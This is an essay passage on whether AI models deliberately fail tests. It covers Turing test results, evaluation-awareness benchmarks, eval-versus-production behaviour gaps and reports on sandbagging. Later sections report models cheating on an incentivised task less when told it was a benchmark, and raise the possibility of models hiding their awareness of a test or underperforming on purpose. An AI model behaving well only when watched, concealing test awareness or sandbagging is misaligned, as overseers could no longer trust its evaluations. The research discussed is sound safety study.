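Temtsin and colleagues also object to the use of personas. They compare the young, slangy character in one of Jones and Bergen's earlier tests with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a 2014 contest. Judges may have excused Goostman's mistakes because of its supposed age and background. On this view, a model with a persona passes because someone wrote a clever disguise for it.

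Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than a person talking to the same judge. This is a good answer to the charge that slang alone explains the results, but a weaker defence of the claim that the models themselves understood the test, which matters more for McDonald's line.

### Passing with no reason to fail

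GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test after its instructions told it that it was taking one. On the strong reading of the line, it should have failed on purpose. Because the line is about "any AI", this one exception is enough to make that reading false. LLaMa and GPT-5 also passed.

A defender of the line could deny that these models are "smart enough" in the sense the soap star meant. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes three positions: that language models have passed and show signs of thinking, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they haven't passed at all. Under either of the last two, these results wouldn't refute the line, but it would no longer apply to the chatbots that people quote it about.

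A more promising explanation is that the models had no reason to fail. Nobody had threatened to destroy a model that passed, and their instructions told them to try to pass. Jones and Bergen's results refute the claim that intelligence alone would make a machine fail, but they don't show what GPT-4.5 would have done under the Hamilton laws.

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the short instructions and 73% with the long ones, which added the persona of a shy young person who uses slang. The lower score therefore didn't reflect its full ability. The model could have been failing deliberately, as in McDonald's line, but the simpler explanation is that the persona gave it information about what judges find human. Both sets of instructions told it to convince the judge, and if it had its own reasons for holding back, a persona would be unlikely to change them.

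Bergen favours that explanation, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. People worked much of that out for them. Before the main experiment, Jones and Bergen tried seven models and five sets of instructions and kept the combinations that performed best.

The line assumes that a machine able to pass must understand the test well enough to choose its result, but GPT-4.5 needed coaching to do well. The weak reading still holds, because failing takes much less insight than passing. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model with no instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. Newer models may need less coaching than GPT-4.5 did.

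### Noticing a test

Jones and Bergen told their models about the test. Safety testers usually don't, because they want to see what a model does when it thinks the situation is real. To fail such a test on purpose, a model would need to recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognise a test. They collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues summarise and extend this work in *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

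The researchers scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is roughly the chance that a model, given one transcript of each kind, rates the test as more test-like. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent used tools to carry out a task in several steps.

Li and colleagues built a newer set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and tried it on 12 models. They noticed that the best wording of the question differed between models, so they wrote 20 questions and used a sample of the transcripts to pick the best ones for each model, up to five. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

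Different questions about the same transcript could also produce contradictory answers. For transcripts from some programming and office-work tests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the purpose was to measure a model's performance. But when asked where those transcripts came from, it usually answered that they came from a test. A realistic task can look like both useful work and part of an exam, so "recognising a test" may not be a single yes-or-no ability.

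Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because their questions ask directly about testing. That holds only if the model answers honestly. A model could hide its evaluation awareness by giving wrong answers on purpose, and they say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this. The soap star's remark applies to the benchmark too, because a model smart enough to spot a test might also know not to admit it.

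*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports the highest figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether an AI behaves as its developers intend.

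Considering that a conversation might be a test is not the same as being sure that it is, and a model that suspected a test in every conversation would reach 100% on that measure without being able to tell tests from real use. Needham's and Li's scores are lower, but they measure that ability directly, because a model loses marks for mistaking real use for a test.

Checking a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test can also miss cases when the model notices the test but doesn't mention it. Li and colleagues cite research in which models that don't reason in writing before they answer mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, although they didn't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

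### What models do about it

A model that identifies a conversation as a likely test won't necessarily fail it deliberately. A student who realises that a conversation is an oral exam usually tries harder.

Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the method from the company's report on Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examines the model's internal workings during test conversations, and a second AI scores how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of conversations scored high enough to connect that awareness with a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.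 Without the direction, the 43% could include conversations where the model behaved better, worse or just more cautiously.

OpenAI researchers tested the effect more directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and other obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six made the right decision less often in the tests.

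The line predicts that machines will do worse when someone is examining them, and this result supports it less than it first appears to. Simply telling a model that it was in a test didn't significantly change its performance. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it.

The gap was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. These models may have been trying to do well on a test they had misunderstood. An examiner who looked only at the scores could mistake this misunderstanding for deliberate underperformance.

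A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an incentive to cheat, sometimes adding a sentence saying the task was from a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

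The two results may be consistent, because peralice's sentence told the model that examiners were testing it and roughly what they were measuring. Fable 5.2 may have taken the sentence as a hint to follow the rules, which doesn't require any wish to deceive.

Even so, its behaviour is closer to an aeai's than scoring low would be. In a safety test, the equivalent of an aeai failing the Turing test is a model behaving well while it thinks someone is checking. A model that behaved well only then would seem safer than it is.

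The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) by the law firm CMS. CMS adds that people don't typically underperform for strategic reasons, though some men deliberately failed draft examinations during the Vietnam War.

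The institute based its report on two years of research covering more than 30 systems, so the finding is more than an anecdote. But the report predates Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are better able to recognise a test than the models it covered. A model that underperformed convincingly would also leave little evidence for an examiner to find. The finding shows that some models have the skill the soap star describes, though a person gave those models the reason to use it.
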